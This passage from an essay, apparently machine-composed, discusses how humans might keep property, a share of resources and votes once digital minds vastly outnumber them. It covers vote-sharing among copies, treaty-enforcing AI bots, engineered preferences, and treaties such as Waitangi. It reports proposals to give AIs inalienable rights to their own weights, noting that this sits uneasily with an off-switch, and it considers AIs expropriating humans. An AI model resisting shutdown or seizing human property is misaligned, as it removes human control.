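Zimbabwe supports only half of the argument. The economy shrank in nearly every year from 2000 to 2008 and, as Assadi would expect, expropriation spread beyond white farmers. The UN estimated that about 700,000 people lost their homes, their livelihoods or both when the government demolished urban settlements in 2005. But Mugabe went ahead with expropriation because he cared more about staying in office than about the economy.

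A more serious objection is that a secure property system can exclude a whole group. In the American South before the Civil War, the law protected white people's property well and treated millions of Black people as property. White owners did not fear losing the same protection, because the line between the groups was clear to everyone. The line between humans and AIs would be at least as clear. Assadi replies that most such divisions never lead to war, and that mixed groups of humans and AIs could compete with one another instead. He also thinks that denying AIs rights would itself make the division matter. His reply is good while humans and AIs work in the same firms, but much weaker when humans only collect dividends.

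Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, doubted that AIs would fear becoming obsolete, because engineers can inspect and change an AI far more easily than a brain, and upgrades might keep it useful indefinitely. Assadi answered that humans might be upgraded too, and that an emulation would be as easy to alter as an AI. Being easy to alter would help emulations more than biological humans.

Filan also worried that one violation would make the next more likely, and imagined each AI having a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate someone. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent. The others might stop it, as Assadi suggests, but they would have to act every time an AI tried.

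AI owners would also have no reason to treat a uniform land tax as theft, even if only data centres could afford it. So humans would need both secure title and an entrenched limit on such taxes.

Giving AIs rights might also make it harder to stop a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already balance rights against one another, and that nothing in existing law would prevent an off-switch for AIs with rights. American law does let officials act in an emergency and hold the hearing later, for example when they destroy spoiled food. An off-switch would be harder to reconcile with the proposal in *Against Coercion* (2026) to give each AI an inalienable right to own its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the computers it needs. That right would entrench the position of digital minds as firmly as any clause written for humans would entrench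 theirs.

### How large a share to reserve

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. The first policy gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to the super-beneficiaries, and the third gives the super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. Someone who wanted only to maximise total well-being would lose almost nothing by choosing the third policy over the second. Shulman and Bostrom think that humans, too, might find the third policy more than 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because a digital economy could be so rich. Both sides therefore have reason to agree on the third policy before they know who will win.

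*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom never derive the 90 per cent figure, and that they presumably assume extra wealth matters little to people who are already very rich. The value of a share also depends on what is being divided. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, 0.01 per cent of it would equal all of today's output. Growth on that scale would take a little over 13 years if the economy doubled every year. But 0.01 per cent of the Earth's land is an area about the size of Montenegro, which could not hold 8 billion people. Humans would therefore do better to ask for most of the Earth's surface and very little of space.

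In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman list several possible minimums for humanity, and say the case for each is weaker than the case for the one before. The first would give everyone at least a fantastically good life. The next would also give each person a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for 8 billion people comes to 0.0008 per cent in total. The last would give present-day humanity control of a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, such as 10 per cent.

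In the late stage a 10 per cent share would hardly be a privilege, since humans would be 9 per cent of the population. If the digital population then grew to 800 billion, each human would have about eleven times as much as each digital mind. *Questions about and Objections to* notes that few people object when disabled citizens receive benefits that others do not, because their needs are greater. Greater need would justify giving humans enough for food and housing, but not a fixed share regardless of how many digital minds there were.

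### Sharing one vote among copies

A reserved share of wealth is not safe if digital voters can repeal it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their voting power with their copies, and that a similar rule could be fair to digital minds. Nobody could then win an election by making more voters. They do not work out the effect on any particular population, but in the late stage it depends heavily on where the copies come from.

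| Origin of the 80 billion digital minds | Human votes | Digital votes | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any origin, with a full vote each | 8 billion | 80 billion | 9% |
| 8 billion digital originals and their copies | 8 billion | 8 billion | 50% |
| 1 billion digital originals and their copies | 8 billion | 1 billion | 89% |
| Ten emulations of every human | 0.7 billion | 7.3 billion | 9% |
| 1,000 emulations each of one human in 100 | 7.9 billion | 0.1 billion | 99% |

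If every human made ten emulations, sharing votes would give biological humans the same share of the vote as equal voting did. If a few people made all the emulations, biological humans would keep almost total control, and each emulation would have about a thousandth of a vote.

Developers could get around the rule by training a new mind that differed slightly from the old one, so the law would have to decide how much difference makes a new voter. Copies also change over time, and one that had lived its own life for fifty years could reasonably object to still having an eightieth of a vote because it began as a copy. Human children do not have to share their parents' votes. Giving each copy a full vote after some years would answer the objection, but like a residence rule it would only delay the return to 9 per cent.

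### AI systems that enforce treaties

All these rules need someone to enforce them, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could do it. Two parties who distrust each other could build a "treaty bot", an AI system that holds both to an agreement. Because developers can copy the system exactly, its enforcement need not weaken over generations, as it might with successive human officials.

The parties could build the bot together, but one might hide a flaw that the other could not find. Or the less sophisticated party could design the bot and the more sophisticated one could inspect it, but this fails if the less sophisticated party cannot build one good enough for the job. By the late stage, humans would almost certainly be the less sophisticated party. They would do better to settle the design while they could still understand it, but an early bot might then have to police minds far more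 capable than itself.

Bostrom and Shulman also note that the same technology could enforce tyranny as easily as minority rights. For most purposes, a treaty bot would need at least human-level intelligence, so it might be a digital mind itself. They hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but a bot free to resign would be a less reliable guardian.

### Engineered consent and treaties between peoples

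Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting humans by shaping what digital minds want. Developers could ensure that a large majority of digital minds were happy, wanted to preserve human privileges, and would design their successors to want the same. That majority would then not try to repeal the protections. Their agreement might not justify the protections, however, because humans would have arranged it before those minds existed.

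Shulman and Bostrom compare choosing an AI's preferences to genetically engineering children to have particular attitudes, which many people would think wrong even if they approve of teaching children values. They see two differences. Parents can leave their children's genes alone, but a programmer has to give an AI some preferences, so it may be reasonable to choose ones with good results. An engineered child might also have other desires that conflict with the implanted one, but developers might be able to build a digital mind without that conflict.

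The first point shows that developers must choose, but not that they may choose in their own favour. A judge must also decide every case, but she may not hear one about her own house. The second point addresses the worry about suffering but not the one about fairness, since someone designed to enjoy serving would still be a servant.

It matters which preferences the developers instil. People teach their children not to steal, and a digital mind brought up to respect everyone's property, including that of other digital minds, would have little to complain about. A mind built to think that humans deserve ten times its own share would have a much better complaint. A sensible test is whether the terms would be fair to a digital mind without the engineered preference. If they would, the preference only makes a fair arrangement more stable. If they would not, consent does not make them fair, and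 the authorship objection becomes much stronger because humans would have determined the digital minds' opinions as well as written the law.

Developers could leave digital minds free to reconsider, which would make their consent worth more but the protection less certain. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. But no earlier version exists to approve a mind's first preferences.

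Treaties with Indigenous peoples did not have this problem, because both parties existed and had interests before they met. That did not make the treaties fair or safe. In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokee the land they had not ceded, but in 1838 its army removed them. Assadi thinks this was irrational as well as wrong, because it left other peoples to the west with no reason to trust American promises. He treats Tasmania differently because he thinks the Aboriginal people there had no authorities the British could negotiate with. But a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to leave the main island in the early 1830s by making promises that the government did not keep. Thousands of their descendants live in Tasmania today.

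The Treaty of Waitangi is the closest precedent for what humans would be attempting. In 1840 there were perhaps 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans in New Zealand, so the chiefs agreed terms while their people were still much stronger. Settlers outnumbered Māori within twenty years, and in 1877 a judge called the treaty "a simple nullity", but Māori kept citing it. In 1975 parliament set up a tribunal to hear complaints about breaches, and in 1985 it let the tribunal consider claims going back to 1840. The Crown has since returned some land and paid compensation, though for only a small part of what Māori lost.

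Humans could try to reach a similar agreement in the middle stage, when digital minds own property and humans still have votes to offer them. They would have to negotiate with minds that human companies had trained, so humans would have shaped some of those minds' preferences. The agreement would be more convincing if the digital minds came from rival developers, had their own lawyers and had the right to refuse. None of the negotiators could speak for the 72 billion digital minds still to come, just as the chiefs who signed at Waitangi could not consult their grandchildren.
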